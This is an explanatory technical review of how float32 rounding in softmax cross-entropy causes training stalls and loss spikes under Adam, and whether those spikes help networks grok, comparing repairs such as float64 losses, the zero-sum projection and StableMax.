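Let h be the feature vector that enters the last layer, and let wₖ be that layer's row of weights for class k, so that zₖ = wₖ·h. If gₖ is the gradient on logit k, a step of gradient descent changes the row by −ηgₖh. With K classes, the mean row w̄ = (1/K) Σ wₖ therefore changes by

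−(η/K) (Σ gₖ) h

In exact arithmetic the sum is zero and w̄ never moves. After collapse, the sum equals r, the total probability that the network still gives to the wrong classes, which is about exp(−m). If all examples have collapsed with roughly the same r, averaging over the batch gives

w̄ ← w̄ − (ηr/K) h̄

where h̄ is the mean feature vector. Features that come out of a ReLU are never negative, so they cannot cancel in the average, and h̄ is generally not zero. The mean classifier weight thus drifts steadily in the direction opposite to the mean feature.

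This drift shifts all the logits of an example by the same amount, so it cannot change a prediction by itself. It can matter only through its effect on the features.

### Numerical feature inflation

The gradient of the loss with respect to an example's features is Σ gₖwₖ. Splitting each row into the mean and a remainder, wₖ = w̄ + wₖ*, gives

Σ gₖwₖ = (Σ gₖ) w̄ + Σ gₖwₖ*

In exact arithmetic the first term is zero, so the features do not respond to w̄ at all. After collapse it becomes rw̄. Liu and colleagues assume that the second term averages out over balanced classes, which leaves

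h̄ ← h̄ − ηrw̄

Since w̄ points away from h̄, subtracting it makes h̄ longer. A longer h̄ then pushes w̄ further in the opposite direction, a feedback loop called numerical feature inflation.

Its growth rate follows from adding and subtracting the two update rules:

h̄ − √K w̄ ← (1 + ηr/√K) (h̄ − √K w̄)

h̄ + √K w̄ ← (1 − ηr/√K) (h̄ + √K w̄)

The first combination grows exponentially and the second decays toward zero. After enough steps h̄ ≈ −√K w̄, so the two vectors point in opposite directions and grow at the same rate.

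For example, suppose K = 4 and ηr is an exaggerated 0.2, the mean feature h̄ has length 1, and the mean weight w̄ starts at zero. The negative sign means w̄ points in the opposite direction to h̄.

| Step | Mean weight w̄ | Mean feature h̄ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | −0.56 | 1.47 |
| 20 | −1.65 | 3.42 |
| 50 | −29.3 | 58.7 |

Liu and colleagues measured the same pattern. The mean feature grew slowly until most examples had collapsed, then grew rapidly. The cosine between w̄ and h̄ approached −1. Because w̄·h̄ is part of every logit, all the logits fell together, and even those of the correct classes became strongly negative.

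### Why the loop needs Adam

With realistic numbers, plain gradient descent would barely start this loop. At the float32 cliff, r is about 6 × 10⁻⁸. With 97 classes and a learning rate of 10⁻³, each step multiplies the two means by 1 + 6 × 10⁻¹², so they would take more than 160 billion steps to grow by a factor of e.

Adam makes the loop fast enough to affect training. When gradients are very small, its effective learning rate is η/ε = 100,000, and the same growth takes about 1,650 steps. This also fits the run in which Liu and colleagues switched to gradient descent with that learning rate and still saw a spike.

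The theorem covers only gradient descent, while almost all the experiments use Adam. Adam behaves most like gradient descent when the gradients are much smaller than ε. Liu and colleagues measured gradients averaging about 3 × 10⁻⁹ before a spike, roughly a third of ε, so the approximation is only rough there. When the gradients are well above ε, Adam's steps have a nearly constant size, and the two means should grow steadily instead of exponentially.

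Adam can also move w̄ without rounding error, because it rescales each weight's gradient separately. Suppose a steady gradient of (−3.05, 1.52, 1.52) × 10⁻⁸ acts on three rows, with a feature of 1. Adam moves the correct row up by 0.75η and each wrong row down by 0.60η, so the mean row w̄ falls by 0.15η per step. After collapse, it falls by 0.40η per step. Rounding therefore strengthens a drift that Adam may already produce. Over a batch of balanced classes, much of Adam's own drift should cancel, and judging by the float64 runs, the rest is not enough to cause spikes.

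The derivation also assumes neural collapse, a pattern that classifiers often approach after long training. The features of each class shrink to a single point, these points are evenly spaced around their mean, and each row of the classifier aligns with its class. The derivation further assumes that the classes are balanced, that r stays nearly constant, and that the earlier layers are flexible enough to move the features wherever the gradient points. Liu and colleagues note that the last assumption may fail in shallow networks, which could be why Nanda and colleagues had trouble finding slingshots in them.

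They also did not test linear networks. Thilak and colleagues had seen slingshots in a network with six linear layers, where the part of the proof that relies on ReLU does not apply. That result is not a counterexample, because the loop needs only a nonzero mean feature, which a linear network can have.

### How the correct-class gradient returns

The loss stays at zero as long as every example remains above the cliff, so inflation produces a spike only if some margins fall. Liu and colleagues argue that they fall because examples move at different speeds. The term that pushes an example's features along h̄ is proportional to that example's r, which is largest for those nearest the decision boundary. After enough growth, the spread within a class becomes as large as the distance between classes. An update that moves two class means apart can then push an outlier towards the boundary.

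A large h̄ also magnifies small alignment errors. In the idealised state, h̄ is perpendicular to every wₖ*, so its length does not affect the margins. But if h̄ has length 100 and a remainder wₖ* of length 1 is one degree away from perpendicular, the logit of class k shifts by about 1.7, which is enough to bring an example with a margin of 18 back below 16.6.

Liu and colleagues argue for this part of the account but do not prove it. The proof of exponential growth assumes neural collapse, while the gradient can return only if the features have left that state. They also have only a hypothesis about why h̄ and the logits return to their earlier size after a spike while the weight norms hardly change. They suggest that training gradually aligns the weights with patterns in the inputs, which strengthens the features, and that the sudden update destroys this alignment.

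The correct-class gradient may return more abruptly than Liu and colleagues calculate, because the logits are falling. In PyTorch, the rounding error in the stored logarithm grows with the magnitude of the largest logit. If the correct logit has sunk to −1,000, neighbouring float32 numbers there are about 6 × 10⁻⁵ apart. The gradient would then stay at zero until the margin fell to about 10.4, and return at 6 × 10⁻⁵, about 500 times the value of 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ that they use.

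### What the size of the step can prove

In the run with β₂ = 0.95, Liu and colleagues estimated that the returning gradient would produce an update of about 4 × 10⁻⁴, which matched the update they measured. Updates of that size made the predictions almost random and raised the loss from zero to about 1 or more.

The agreement is weaker evidence for rounding than it seems, because Adam's first step after the gradient returns cannot be much larger than η(1 − β₁)/√(1 − β₂), however large that gradient is. The table compares this limit with the estimate for three values of β₂, with β₁ = 0.9 and η = 10⁻³.

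| β₂ | Step for a gradient of 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ | Step for a very large gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.95 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.999 | 9.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.2 × 10⁻³ |

At β₂ = 0.95, any sudden gradient above about 10⁻⁷ produces nearly the same step, whatever its cause. The measurement therefore confirms that a gradient returned abruptly but gives little information about its size. At β₂ = 0.999, the two predictions differ by a factor of three, so measuring there is more informative. Liu and colleagues report that the updates they measured at β₂ = 0.9 and 0.999 also agreed with their calculation.

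The estimate also treats the network as a single number. In a batch of 512 equations, one returning example contributes only 1/512 of its gradient to the average. If the features have a norm of 100 spread over 128 entries, a correct-class gradient of 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ adds about 2 × 10⁻⁹ to the gradient of a classifier weight. To reach the value in the estimate, nearly 60 examples would have to return together, or one would have to fall about four units below the cliff.

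### Restoring the zero sum

A more direct test of the mechanism is to repair the sum without repairing the correct-class gradient. Liu and colleagues subtracted the average entry from the logit gradient of every example:

gₖ ← gₖ − (1/K) Σ gⱼ

In the three-class example, the zero-sum projection changes (0, 1.52, 1.52) × 10⁻⁸ to (−1.02, 0.51, 0.51) × 10⁻⁸. With the projection applied throughout training, the spikes disappeared.

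With plain gradient descent, this intervention removes only the two halves of the feedback loop, which are the drift of w̄ and the term rw̄ in the feature gradient. Subtracting the same number from every entry doesn't change how the rows of the classifier move relative to one another, so for given features, the differences between the logits change exactly as they would without the projection. With Adam, the intervention is less precise because the subtraction also changes how Adam rescales each weight.

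With 97 classes, the projection restores only about 1% of the correct logit's true gradient. The spikes can therefore disappear while most of the gradient whose absence causes the stall is still missing.

### Networks with and without spikes

The spikes occur in several kinds of network and across a range of dataset sizes. On division modulo 97, Liu and colleagues found them in a transformer and in a fully connected network. On CIFAR-10, they occurred in all 20 runs with a fully connected network, a vision transformer and the convolutional network VGG11 with and without batch normalisation. In full-batch training, where each update uses the whole training set, spikes appeared with 200, 2,000, 20,000 and 50,000 images.

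ResNet18 was the exception, which Liu and colleagues explain by how fast r fell. In the other networks, r fell slowly or stayed nearly constant before a spike, so the growth factor 1 + ηr/√K changed little and the growth could become exponential. In ResNet18, r kept falling quickly. If r falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of steps, the accumulated growth is only a power of n.

This explanation fits the theorem, but it was made after the fact. In exact arithmetic, gradient descent on separable data also makes r fall roughly as 1/n, so the stagnation of r in the other networks still needs explaining. The theorem doesn't explain it, because it assumes that r is nearly constant. One test would be to slow the fall of r in ResNet18, without changing its architecture, and see whether spikes appear.

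A bias term in the last layer made spikes occur earlier. Liu and colleagues attribute this to differences in gradient size. A weight's gradient is proportional to the feature the weight multiplies, and feature norms reached about 100, so the biases lag behind the weights. But Adam normally compensates for such differences, so the explanation can hold only when the gradients are near or below Adam's ε.

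### Batch and layer normalisation

If the mean feature drives the loop, removing it should stop the spikes. Batch normalisation removes it by subtracting each feature's average over the batch. When Liu and colleagues placed batch normalisation directly before the last layer of VGG11, the spikes disappeared. The rounding error that causes the stall remained, so the loss stayed at exactly zero and the examples stayed collapsed.

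Thilak and colleagues had found that batch normalisation did not prevent slingshots in VGG11. They applied it inside the convolutional layers, where a later ReLU makes the features non-negative again and restores a common mean. Liu and colleagues reproduced the spikes with that arrangement, so the two results are consistent once the position of the normalisation is considered.

Layer normalisation placed directly before the classifier did not help. It subtracts an average over the features of a single example, so the examples can still share a common direction. It even made the spikes happen earlier. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because layer normalisation limits the size of the features, so a small change in their angles is enough to push a margin below the cliff.

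Adding layer normalisation to the fully connected network also made the norm of the last layer grow in steps, as Thilak and colleagues had described, instead of continuously. The plateaus that help to define the slingshot effect may therefore depend partly on normalisation, while the spikes do not.

### Label smoothing replaces one kind of spike with another

Label smoothing lowers the target probability of the correct class from 1 to 1 − α and divides α equally among the wrong classes. The loss is then lowest at finite logits. With α = 0.1, the best margin is log(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2, far below the margin where float32 rounding causes spikes. With label smoothing, the rounding spikes disappeared as expected, but Liu and colleagues saw spikes of a different kind.

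They attribute the new spikes to curvature. The curvature of cross-entropy with respect to the logits, summed over all classes, is 1 − Σ qₖ², where qₖ is the predicted probability of class k. Without label smoothing, this goes to zero as the network becomes certain, and it is already roughly 10⁻⁷ at a margin of 16.6. With ten classes and label smoothing of α = 0.1, it settles at about 0.19 instead, so the loss surface stays curved and Adam can remain at the edge of stability late in training.

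Loss spikes after memorisation can thus have at least two causes, and the resulting spikes look much the same on a training curve. Repeating the run with the loss computed in float64 would distinguish them, since higher precision should remove only the spikes that come from rounding.

### A simpler account for runs with weight decay

Margins can fall through inflation, but weight decay can also lower them directly. Barron and colleagues describe a shorter cycle. After the margins have passed the cliff and Adam's second moment has decayed, weight decay or the remaining wrong-class updates pull a few examples back below the cliff. The correct-class gradients for those examples return and cause a loss spike, and the cycle starts again.

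Weight decay can lower margins to the cliff quickly. At η = 10⁻³ and λ = 1, with 31 classes and equal wrong logits, shrinking the last layer alone would bring a margin of 17 down to it in about 20 steps if no gradients opposed it. The square root of the second moment falls by only 18% in that time at β₂ = 0.98. A large spike therefore probably requires examples that stay above the cliff for longer because wrong-class updates keep raising their margins while weight decay lowers them.

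Barron and colleagues also derive where the margin would settle without rounding errors. When the pull of weight decay balances Adam's step for a weight θ,

|g| / (|g| + ε) = λ|θ|

For a small gradient, this gives |g| ≈ ελ|θ|. The gradient is proportional to exp(−m), so the balance is at a margin m near log(1/ε), which is 18.4 at the default ε. The float32 cliff is at 16.6, so training reaches the cliff first. At ε = 10⁻⁷ the balance is at 16.1, below the cliff, and Barron and colleagues report that the standard loss then settles without spikes.

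Without weight decay, this balance doesn't exist, and the margins can keep rising past log(1/ε). This may be why Liu and colleagues still saw occasional spikes at ε = 10⁻⁶. Weight decay doesn't always prevent spikes either. Barron and colleagues saw repeated spikes with λ = 1 on addition modulo 31, although Liu and colleagues argue that weight decay keeps logits too small for absorption.

To test their account, Barron and colleagues rewrote the cross-entropy so that the correct-class gradient stays accurate above the cliff. The margins then passed 16.6 smoothly and the spikes disappeared, with and without weight decay. This confirms that rounding in the loss causes the spikes, but it doesn't show which of the two accounts is right, because an accurate gradient also sums to zero and so prevents inflation.

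The zero-sum projection is more useful for telling the two explanations apart. It still leaves the correct-class gradient far too small above the cliff, so the gradient should still jump when weight decay lowers a margin below it. Barron and colleagues write that the projection eliminates the spikes. If that also holds in their runs with weight decay, the gradients' failure to sum to zero matters in those runs too, and the sudden return of a gradient does not fully explain the spikes.

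Training with hinge loss would be another useful test. This loss is exactly zero once the correct logit exceeds every other by a fixed amount, so its gradients can vanish and return without any rounding, and they always sum to zero across the logits. Spikes under hinge loss with Adam would show that gradients vanishing and returning can be enough to cause spikes, even though rounding error is what makes this happen with cross-entropy.

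### Mini-batches and language models

Most of these experiments used very large batches and no weight decay, and ran far longer than normal training. Liu and colleagues also trained VGG11 in batches of 256 images. After a million steps, about half of the examples had collapsed, but no spikes appeared. The other half still produced gradients for the correct class, which kept Adam's second moment from decaying and its steps from becoming too large.

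The mean feature and the logits still inflated in this run, growing rapidly late in training. Subtracting w̄ or adding batch normalisation before the classifier slowed this growth considerably. Rounding may therefore affect training even when the loss does not spike.

In a language model, by contrast, higher precision made the logits larger. Liu and colleagues trained a model with 110 million weights on FineWeb, a collection of web text, for 100,000 steps of about 131,000 tokens each. In a typical step, around 4,000 tokens had a loss of exactly zero. Many were parts of fixed phrases, such as "org" after "example". By the end of training, the mean logit reached 183 with the loss in float32 and 498 with the loss in float64.

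They attribute this to unequal word frequencies. Common tokens pull the output weights and the features in a shared direction, so w̄ becomes large even without rounding error. Because w̄ and the mean feature point the same way, they reinforce each other and drive the logits up. Softmax collapse pushes w̄ against the mean feature, which partly counteracts this growth. Removing w̄ stabilised the logits, as expected if the shared direction is responsible.

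That result does not prove that the broken sum held back the float32 model. Applying the zero-sum projection while keeping the loss in float32 would test this. If the broken sum is the cause, the mean logit should rise towards the float64 value.

The language-model result also differs from an earlier report by Wortsman and colleagues, who found that the average logit of small language models drifted towards minus infinity. Inflation pushes logits in the same direction, so Liu and colleagues at first suspected a common cause. They tried to reproduce the drift in models with 19 million and 150 million weights, using two software frameworks, but did not succeed.

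Liu and colleagues warn that rounding in the loss could become a serious problem as training moves to lower precision. In bf16, the cliff is at a margin of 5.5, which a confident model can easily exceed. But their language model used bf16 for most calculations and float32 for the loss, which keeps the cliff at 16.6. Barron and colleagues consider margins above 16.6 uncommon in standard large-scale training. The risk is therefore greatest when the loss is also calculated in lower precision.

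## Whether the loss spikes help a network generalise

A loss spike that starts with a rounding error can still help a network generalise. Thilak and colleagues trained transformers on division without weight decay, and the transformers generalised only after a series of spikes. The spikes may have helped, or the transformers may have generalised despite them.

### Test accuracy rises in steps

When Liu and colleagues trained a network on division modulo 97 with Adam and no weight decay, test accuracy rose in jumps that coincided with the loss spikes, and reached 100% after 500,000 training steps. Thilak and colleagues saw a weaker form of this pattern in a vision transformer trained on all of CIFAR-10. The transformer's test accuracy peaked very late in training, in the epochs after a slingshot. They also varied Adam's β₁ and β₂ on their synthetic data, and the highest validation accuracies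 came from runs with slingshots.

The steps in test accuracy within a single run are better evidence than the comparison between values of ε, because the optimizer's settings stay the same. If the ordinary updates between spikes produced all the improvement, test accuracy should also rise between spikes. But the gain could come from either the sudden jump in the weights or the recovery afterwards, when the margins are low and the gradients are large again. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) treats the link between slingshots and grokking only as an empirical association.

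To show that the spikes cause the gains, one has to remove the spikes and measure test accuracy. Liu and colleagues removed them in several ways, but reported the effect on training loss and not on test accuracy.

### Why a spike might help

Liu and colleagues interpret the spikes as perturbations that push the network out of its current low-loss state, so that training resumes in another region of the loss surface. They suggest this may lead to flatter solutions, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, and that these may generalise better.

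Prieto and colleagues conjecture that the large update in a spike moves the network away from full softmax collapse, so the gradients of the correct classes return and learning can continue. This would explain the steps in test accuracy, since the network would learn only between a spike and the next collapse. However, their networks with two hidden layers stalled under AdamW with 40% of the pairs and no weight decay, so a collapse does not reliably lead to a helpful spike.

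Nanda and colleagues speculate that slingshots act as implicit regularisation, favouring a simpler, generalising solution over a more complicated one. They do not say how a spike would do this. A large disturbance might destroy memorised answers more easily than a general rule, so the rule would survive more spikes.

Thilak and colleagues instead suggest that the slingshot may be a self-correcting scheme, in which each spike stops the growth of the last layer's weight norm and lets the features change again.

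Experiments can distinguish these explanations. If a spike helps only by moving the weights, a jump of the same length in a random direction should help just as much. If it helps by favouring simpler solutions, the real spike should work better than the random jump. If it helps by reversing softmax collapse, neither should be necessary once the loss is computed accurately.

### Grokking without spikes

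Spikes are not necessary when something else regularises the network. Nanda and colleagues concluded this from one-layer transformers that grokked without slingshots. Their conclusion does not cover unregularised runs, where spikes and grokking are most closely linked.

Thilak and colleagues also looked for ways to get the same generalisation without slingshots. They trained their transformer on division, addition and multiplication with weight decay coefficients between 0 and 1. As weight decay increased, the slingshot cycles disappeared and the network reached high validation accuracy without the long delay.

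The paper's main text describes training with weight decay as stable, but the appendix reports that the loss and accuracy curves still showed instability. Barron and colleagues saw repeated spikes with a weight decay of 1, which fits the appendix better. So the weight-decay runs show that a network can generalise without the full slingshot cycle, but not that it can do so without any spikes.

The other control used by Thilak and colleagues was normalisation. They scaled the feature vector and each row of the classifier to length 1, so that their product w·h is the cosine of the angle between them, and divided it by a temperature τ:

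z = w·h / τ

A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so at τ = 0.25 every logit lies between −4 and 4, and no two logits can differ by more than 8. With 97 classes, the network can then give the correct class a probability of at most

1 / (1 + 96 exp(−8)) ≈ 0.97

The gradient of the correct class therefore never falls below about 0.03 in size, which is hundreds of thousands of times the limit at which float32 rounding would remove it, so softmax collapse cannot occur at this temperature.

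On division, the network with temperature τ = 0.25 fitted the training data, showed no instability and still generalised late. On multiplication, it reached almost perfect validation accuracy. Grokking can thus occur without softmax collapse or loss spikes. Lower temperatures fitted the training data better but made training unstable.

On subtraction, the network again generalised almost perfectly at τ = 0.25, but instability appeared very late in training. Rounding in the softmax cannot have caused the instability, because the logits were too close together. The edge of stability is a more likely cause, as with label smoothing.

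Thilak and colleagues suggest that preventing uncontrolled growth in the weight norms may be the most important factor in all these cases. But weight decay and normalisation also limit the logits, and the networks in *When Data Falls Short* grokked while their weight norm kept rising. An explanation based on logits therefore fits the controls at least as well as one based on norms.

### Spikes in networks with weight decay

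Barron and colleagues argue that the effect of a spike depends on what controls the weight norm. They compared standard cross-entropy with their rewritten version, fixed cross-entropy, which does not produce the spikes. They trained networks on addition modulo 31 with weight decay, in float32 and with five random seeds. Final test accuracy averaged 94 ± 5% with the standard loss and 100 ± 0% with the fixed loss, and networks trained with the fixed loss grokked sooner on all five seeds.

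The difference in final accuracy is small for five runs with that much variation, and it depends on when training stops. A spike just before the end lowers the final score even if the network would soon have recovered. The difference in speed is more convincing, because if neither loss were faster on average, the fixed loss would be faster on all five seeds only about once in 32 attempts.

However, fixing the loss both removes the spikes and restores the correct-class gradient, and restoring the gradient could speed up grokking by itself. The zero-sum projection helps separate the two effects because it removes the spikes but leaves most of that gradient missing.

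At the default ε of 10⁻⁸, networks trained with the projection reached 98 ± 3%, between the other two results. At ε = 10⁻¹², they reached only 49%, compared with 96% for the standard loss, which had spikes, and almost 100% for the fixed loss. The average final margin was 18.9 with the projection, well above the cliff at 16.6, but 15.1 with the standard loss. This fits the proposal by Prieto and colleagues that spikes keep bringing examples back from collapse.

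A spike may therefore help a network generalise when its loss has a rounding error, but having no rounding error may be better still. However, the projection's low accuracy at ε = 10⁻¹² could partly be a side effect of how the projection changes Adam's rescaling.

### Spikes without weight decay or layer normalisation

The most damaging spikes occurred in networks with neither weight decay nor layer normalisation. On a² + b² modulo 97, Barron and colleagues found that the standard and fixed losses gave nearly the same test accuracy until it reached 61%. Around step 1,250, the margin reached the limit of float32 precision. A single spike then cut test accuracy to 23% with the standard loss, while accuracy rose smoothly to 85% with the fixed loss. On a³ + b modulo 97, a spike cut test accuracy from 60% to 21%.

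The two versions matched so closely before the cliff that the later difference is good evidence that rounding caused the damage. But spikes do not always hurt networks trained without weight decay or layer normalisation. Liu and colleagues used neither in their main runs on modular arithmetic, and they report that test accuracy rose with each spike and eventually reached 100%.

The two sets of runs differ in several ways that could explain this:

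| | Barron and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task, modulo 97 | a² + b² | division |
| Adam's ε | 10⁻¹⁶ | 10⁻⁸ |
| Spikes considered | one, near step 1,250 | many, over 500,000 steps |
| Test accuracy | fell from 61% to 23% | rose in steps to 100% |

A sudden change in the weights can reduce test accuracy more in a network that already answers 61% of the test examples correctly than in one that has only memorised its training data, because the second network has little test accuracy to lose. The number of spikes also matters, since one spike can harm generalisation even if a long series of them eventually improves it.

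The very small ε probably made the spike worse. At ε = 10⁻¹⁶, a weight with a steady gradient of only 10⁻¹⁵ moves by about 91% of the learning rate at each step, but at the default ε it would barely move. A spike can therefore disturb many more weights.

### Layer normalisation and an accidental learning-rate decay

Barron and colleagues offer a different explanation of why spikes might appear to help networks that have layer normalisation before the output layer and no weight decay. Multiplying the weights before the normalisation layer by a constant leaves the logits unchanged, so only the direction of these weights matters. If a spike makes the weight vector longer, later steps of the same length change its direction less. Without weight decay, nothing pulls the norm back down, so the spike acts as an accidental learning-rate decay.

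They did not test this. None of their reported runs uses layer normalisation, and for networks that do, they refer to work by Thilak and colleagues and Prieto and colleagues.

The geometric argument is sound, but the effect may be small. Liu and colleagues measured an update of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per weight at a spike. Changing 450,000 weights by that amount gives a step of length 0.27. If the weight vector has length 30 and the step is perpendicular to it, its length grows by only 0.004%. A thousand full Adam steps at a learning rate of 10⁻³, in unrelated perpendicular directions, would lengthen it by about 22%. A noticeable decay would therefore have to come from the whole unstable period after a spike, or from many spikes.

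It is also unclear why a lower learning rate would help. After memorisation, the weights still have to change direction, and a lower rate turns them less at each step, which should lengthen the delay. Decaying the rate could help if the network were too unstable to settle on a good solution. One could test this by measuring the norm around each spike and then applying the same learning-rate decay to a network with the fixed loss.

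### The missing experiment

To settle most of this question, researchers could train an unregularised network with layer normalisation, the kind in which spikes and grokking seem to go together, and calculate the loss accurately to remove the spikes. They would train it for at least as long as the same network with spikes needed to grok, and see whether it still grokked. No published experiment appears to have combined these conditions.

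The float64 runs by Liu and colleagues, which had no weight decay and no spikes, came close to testing whether spikes help a network generalise, but the paper does not report their test accuracy. It also lists 100,000 training steps for modular arithmetic, a fifth of the number the spiking network needed to reach 100% test accuracy. Even if the float64 network had stayed at chance for all 100,000 steps, it might have generalised later.

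Prieto and colleagues provide the closest evidence on test accuracy. With enough training data, their unregularised networks reached higher test accuracy in float64 than in float32. StableMax, a softmax substitute that grows more slowly than the exponential, let them grok even with 40% of the pairs. Preventing collapse can therefore be enough for grokking. However, these networks were small and fully connected, whereas Thilak and colleagues found the link with slingshots in transformers. StableMax also changes the loss function itself, as well as how it is rounded.

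The proposed benefits of spikes predict different results for the missing experiment:

| Proposed benefit of a spike | Accurate loss, no spikes | What should restore any lost benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Reverses softmax collapse | Network still groks | Nothing needed |
| Moves the weights to a new region | Grokking is later or absent | Random jumps of the same length |
| Favours simpler solutions | Grokking is later or absent | Jumps in the direction of real spikes |
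| Lowers the effective learning rate | Grokking is later or absent | A planned learning-rate decay |

A failure to grok would still be hard to interpret at Adam's default ε. Liu and colleagues cite an estimate that grokking with cross-entropy and no weight decay would take plain gradient descent about 10¹⁰⁰ steps. In the earlier one-weight classifier, that many steps at a learning rate of 1 would raise the margin to about 230. At a learning rate of 10⁻³, Adam could reach the same margin in about 230,000 steps with a negligible ε, but would need roughly 10⁹⁵ steps with the default ε.

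A network without spikes might therefore stay at chance accuracy only because ε had made its updates too small. Ruling this out would also require runs with a far smaller ε and with gradients and optimizer averages stored in float64, because float32 cannot store a gradient as small as 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

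## Repairs to the loss computation, and which problem each one solves

Researchers have repaired the loss by calculating it more precisely, replacing the exponential with a function that grows more slowly, penalising large logits or rewriting the cross-entropy formula. Most of these repairs solve only part of the problem. The table shows their effects on the stall, the spikes and the delay in published experiments.

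| Repair | Changes the loss function? | Stall | Spikes | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss in float64 | No | Postponed | Removed at the default ε | Remains |
| StableMax | Yes | Removed | Not reported | Remains |
| Taylor softmax | Yes | Removed | Not reported | Shorter than with StableMax |
| Penalty on the logits | Yes | Removed | Not reported | Remains |
| Softmax temperature of 100,000 | Only its scale | Postponed | Not reported | Not reported |
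| Label smoothing | Yes | Removed | Replaced by another kind | Full generalisation never comes |
| Zero-sum projection | No, only the gradient | Mostly remains | Removed | Not reported |
| Fixed cross-entropy | No | No rounding error left to cause it | Removed | Shorter with weight decay |

### Float64 moves the cliff

The simplest repair is to compute the loss in float64, which raises the logit margin at which the loss rounds to zero from 16.6 to 36.7. Whether that is enough depends on what else limits the margins.

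With weight decay and the default ε, the margins stop growing long before they reach 36.7. In Barron and colleagues' runs on addition modulo 31 with these settings, networks with a float64 loss reached 100% test accuracy.

Without weight decay, the margins keep growing, so float64 only delays the collapse, as it did in the runs of Prieto and colleagues. They point out that one cannot add precision indefinitely.

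An accurate gradient can also be too small to be useful. Nanda and colleagues found that their transformers did not grok modular addition without weight decay or some other regularisation, even though, according to Barron and colleagues, they used float64 to avoid rounding errors. Adam's ε may explain this. In the earlier one-weight classifier, with a learning rate of 10⁻³ and the default ε, raising the margin from 20 to 21 takes about 9,300 steps, and from 25 to 26 about 1.2 million. On a training curve, this slowdown looks the same as a stall caused by rounding.

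### StableMax: replacing the exponential

Prieto and colleagues designed StableMax to avoid adding very large and very small numbers. It replaces exp(x) in the softmax with

s(x) = x + 1 for x ≥ 0

s(x) = 1 / (1 − x) for x < 0

and divides by the sum as usual, so the probability of class k is s(zₖ) / Σⱼ s(zⱼ). For positive logits s grows linearly, and for negative logits it approaches zero much more slowly than the exponential does.

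The table compares the two functions, in exact arithmetic, on the logits 9, −9 and −9 with the first class correct.

| | Softmax | StableMax |
|---|---|---|
| Transformed logits | 1, 1.52 × 10⁻⁸, 1.52 × 10⁻⁸ | 10, 0.1, 0.1 |
| Sum | 1.0000000305 | 10.2 |
| Probability of the correct class | 0.99999997 | 0.980 |
| Loss | 3.05 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.0198 |
| Gradient on the correct logit | −3.05 × 10⁻⁸ | −0.00196 |

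The StableMax sum avoids softmax's rounding error here because 10 and 0.2 are close enough in size for float32 to add them accurately.

StableMax can still lose the wrong classes' contribution to rounding, but only at much larger logits than softmax. With three classes and logits x, −x and −x, the two wrong classes together contribute 2/(1 + x)² times as much to the StableMax sum as the correct one. Float32 loses this contribution when x exceeds about 5,800, compared with about 8.7 for softmax.

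Prieto and colleagues replaced softmax with StableMax in the network that had stalled, which had two hidden layers and trained on 40% of the pairs modulo 113. The network then grokked without regularisation. StableMax also worked on sparse parity, where the label depends on whether a few hidden positions of a binary string contain an odd or even number of ones.

Networks trained with StableMax still memorised first and generalised later, so it removed the stall but not the delay before generalisation. Their weight norm rose substantially while they generalised, which shows that grokking does not require a falling norm, at least under this loss.

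The solutions also resembled those that networks find with weight decay. In networks that grokked modular addition with StableMax, the output weights consisted mainly of a few frequencies, a pattern that Nanda and colleagues had found in their networks. Prieto and colleagues call this evidence very superficial, but it suggests that the pattern can form without weight decay.

### Why StableMax is not only a numerical repair

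StableMax changes the training objective, because it gives different probabilities from softmax even in exact arithmetic. Prieto and colleagues show that it equals softmax applied to compressed logits, with each positive logit x replaced by log(1 + x) and each negative one by −log(1 − x).

StableMax makes the gradient much larger. In the example above, the gradient on the correct logit is about 64,000 times as large as with softmax and far above Adam's default ε. StableMax therefore prevents both the rounding error and the slowdown that ε causes. Its success shows that the network can generalise from 40% of the pairs, but not whether the rounding error or the slowdown had stopped it before.

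StableMax also reduces the reward for scaling up the logits. With logits 2, 1 and 0 and the first class correct, the StableMax probabilities are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and the loss is 0.69. Scaling up these logits moves the probabilities toward 2/3, 1/3 and 0, so the loss can't fall below about 0.41. Under softmax, the same scaling would bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero, but under StableMax this is possible only if the correct logit is positive and all the others are negative.

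With StableMax, examples with large margins also keep more influence on the gradient. Suppose one training example has logits 9, −9 and −9 and another has 18, −18 and −18. The first example's gradient is about 66 million times as large as the second's with softmax, but only about 7 times as large with StableMax. Lyu and Li's theory of margin maximisation depends on the examples with the smallest margins dominating the gradient late in training, so it does not apply to StableMax.

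Adding a constant to every logit changes the StableMax probabilities, so the gradient entries need not sum to zero. For logits of 2, 1 and 0, with the first class correct, the gradient entries are −1/6, 1/6 and 1/6. The mean classifier weight can therefore drift even without rounding error. This drift should limit itself, because it pushes the logits down and the sum reaches zero once the wrong logits are as far below zero as the correct one is above it. No one has published measurements showing whether StableMax produces loss spikes of its own.

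### StableMax on ordinary tasks

Prieto and colleagues also used StableMax in the loss of the image classifiers and language model they had tested ⊥Grad on. The scores are percentage accuracies, and those for WikiText-103 are top-five accuracies.

| Dataset | Softmax | StableMax |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.17 ± 0.2 | 87.01 ± 0.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.98 ± 0.4 | 60.63 ± 0.4 |
| ImageNet | 69.33 ± 0.04 | 65.87 ± 0.22 |
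| WikiText-103 | 60.48 ± 0.04 | 51.85 ± 0.47 |

StableMax made little difference on the two smaller datasets, but it lowered accuracy by 3.5 points on ImageNet and 8.6 points on WikiText-103. Using it inside the language model's attention layers while keeping softmax in the loss lowered accuracy by only 2 points, to 58.52%.

The number of classes may explain the larger losses, because with many classes StableMax needs much larger logits than softmax to make even moderately confident predictions. To give one of K classes a probability of one half, softmax needs a gap of log(K − 1) between the correct logit and the others. This gap is 6.9 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and 10.8 for the roughly 50,000 tokens of GPT-2. If the correct logit is x and the others are −x, StableMax needs x to be about √(K − 1) − 1, which gives a gap of about 61 for ImageNet and 450 for GPT-2.

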